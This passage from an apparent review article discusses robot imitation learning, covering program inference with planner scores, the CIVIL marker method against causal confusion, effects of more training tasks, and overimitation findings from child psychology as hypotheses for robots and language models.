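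Zandonati and colleagues tested the system on 35 simulated sorting tasks and compared it with a version in which the vision-language model worked without the planner's scores. The table gives the percentage of new scenes in which the inferred program led to the right behavior.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
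| Spatial, with rules such as "if there is a triangle" | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped much more when the system could score its guesses. People who watched the same demonstrations and described the task in words did better than the system's single best guess. The system matched them when it got credit if any of its top five programs was right, but that comparison favors the system, because people gave only one answer.

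The system found the right program for three of four longer tasks with a real robot arm, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. The resulting plans succeeded in 42 percent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 percent after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10 percent. A version that also withheld the scene reconstruction from the vision-language model did better than that, apparently because the programs had been fitted too closely to the objects in the demonstrations.

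These figures leave out dropped objects and missed grasps, because the researchers judged the plans separately from the robot's physical performance. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with the success rates in the Imitator Game. The system also started with a planner that could already pick up, move and place things. It infers the goals of a demonstration but learns no new movements.

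### Marking what matters

A demonstrator can also tell the robot what matters. In *CIVIL*, a method developed by Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), people stick small markers on important objects and describe what they are doing as they steer the robot. The robot still copies actions, but the markers and descriptions affect which parts of the scene its actions depend on.

Dai and colleagues want to prevent causal confusion, in which a policy depends on something that merely accompanied the real cause of the demonstrator's actions. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pick up a cup, and a bowl always stands 10 centimeters to the right of it. "Go to the cup" and "go 10 centimeters to the left of the bowl" then produce identical movements. So does any mixture of the two:

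target = w × (cup position) + (1 − w) × (bowl position − 10)

Every value of w fits the demonstrations perfectly. If someone then moves the bowl 30 centimeters to the right, a policy with a w of 1 still reaches the cup, while a policy with a w of 0.5 misses by 15 centimeters. More demonstrations won't help distinguish these policies if the bowl is always in the same place relative to the cup.

The method uses the markers and the spoken descriptions to find the important objects, and blanks out the rest of each image. A neural network learns to predict the marker positions and the demonstrated actions from what is left. Another network then learns to extract the same information from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or descriptions.

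In one simulated task, researchers trained robots to pick up a red block from the left and right sides of a table, then tested them with the block in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always picked it up, while robots trained by other methods did so less than 20 percent of the time. However, CIVIL had also received images of the block in places all over the table, labeled with its position but without demonstrations of what to do there. These extra labels probably explain part of its success.

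Dai and colleagues also had ten students teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes with each method, the students gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations or about nine with markers and descriptions. The robot trained with the extra information succeeded in over 77 percent of its attempts (roughly 21 of 27), compared with about 40 percent (roughly 11 of 27) for ordinary behavioral cloning. Eight of the students had used robots before, so the markers may be harder for other people to use.

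Markers resemble ostensive cues in that both come from a demonstrator who wants to be understood. But a marker on a cup also identifies the relevant object for the robot, which eye contact alone doesn't do for an infant. The study shows that this information makes copying more robust, but it doesn't test whether a robot would benefit from a signal as general as eye contact.

### Whether more demonstrations would be enough

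Copying might become good enough if engineers collected more data. In the Imitator Game, 14 of the 15 simulated versions did better after ten demonstrations of a new task if they had trained on 45 earlier tasks instead of 15. The best copiers needed little of this earlier training. In simulation, ACT reached 76 percent on new tasks after learning only from the ten demonstrations of each, and 84 percent if it had also trained on other tasks. Its counterpart on the real robot reached 22 and 35 percent.

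More training tasks also helped when the robot had to use a different kind of object. The table gives the average success of the four systems on the real robot after ten demonstrations of each new task.

| Level | 15 training tasks | 30 training tasks | 45 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 44% | 48% |
| 3 | 23% | 28% | 36% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that imitation of intent is unlikely to emerge just from collecting more data or enlarging the part of the system that produces actions. The table partly supports this, because the gap between the two levels was 11 points with 15 tasks and 12 points with 45. But success at level 3 rose by more than half when the number of tasks only tripled, and these results can't show what would happen with a thousand tasks. The researchers also kept most of each system fixed during training to save computing time, so the systems may not have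 benefited fully from the data.

The cup and bowl example suggests that the variety of demonstrations matters as well as their number. If the bowl is always beside the cup, a thousand demonstrations are no better than ten for working out which of the two is relevant. A few demonstrations with the bowl elsewhere would make the cup the better predictor.

### Using the psychology as a source of hypotheses

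Findings about people and animals can suggest which cues a robot might use, but they can't show that the cues will work for it. An infant may respond to eye contact because of an innate tendency, or because of thousands of earlier exchanges with adults. There is no reason to expect a policy to respond to eye contact if its training never included any. The table lists some hypotheses and the machine experiments that would test them.

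| Finding | What an engineer might try | What a machine experiment would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Children dropped an opening step more often when it varied between successes | Vary the steps that seem irrelevant | The robot drops them, and doesn't just perform them some of the time |
| Infants treated an odd method differently when the demonstrator addressed them | Label some recordings as lessons and others as ordinary work | The robot keeps odd steps from lessons, and does better for it |
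| Infants in several laboratories copied a head touch less when the demonstrator's hands were full | Record what the demonstrator was unable to do | The robot infers goals more accurately in new scenes |
| Children copied useless steps more when the steps touched the box | Keep unexplained steps that involve contact and drop others | Contact really predicts which steps matter in the robot's tasks |

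The infant findings are a weak basis for design, because the occupied-hands effect did not appear in every laboratory and may not reflect reasoning about the demonstrator. But a robot might benefit from information about whether a person's hands are full, even if infants ignore it. Testing this would require training one robot with the information and another without it.

The experiments on overimitation also suggest how to test language models, which often receive a few worked examples before a question. A researcher could give a model examples that each reverse a list of numbers before adding them up, which doesn't change the total. The researcher would also measure how often the model reverses lists without the examples, and separately ask it which steps affect the answer. If the model identified reversing as unnecessary and still did it, its behavior would resemble that of the children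 who copied movements they rated as silly.

The resemblance wouldn't show that the model copied for the same reasons as the children. A system trained to continue text may reproduce a pattern just because it appears in the prompt. The researcher could learn more by changing the situation, as psychologists have done with children. Some prompts could warn that the examples may contain pointless steps, and others could include an example that gets the right total without reversing the list. Some could present the procedure as the required format, making reversal part of the task. A model that dropped the step after seeing the shorter example but kept it when the format required it would be distinguishing a means from a rule, whatever process produced the distinction.
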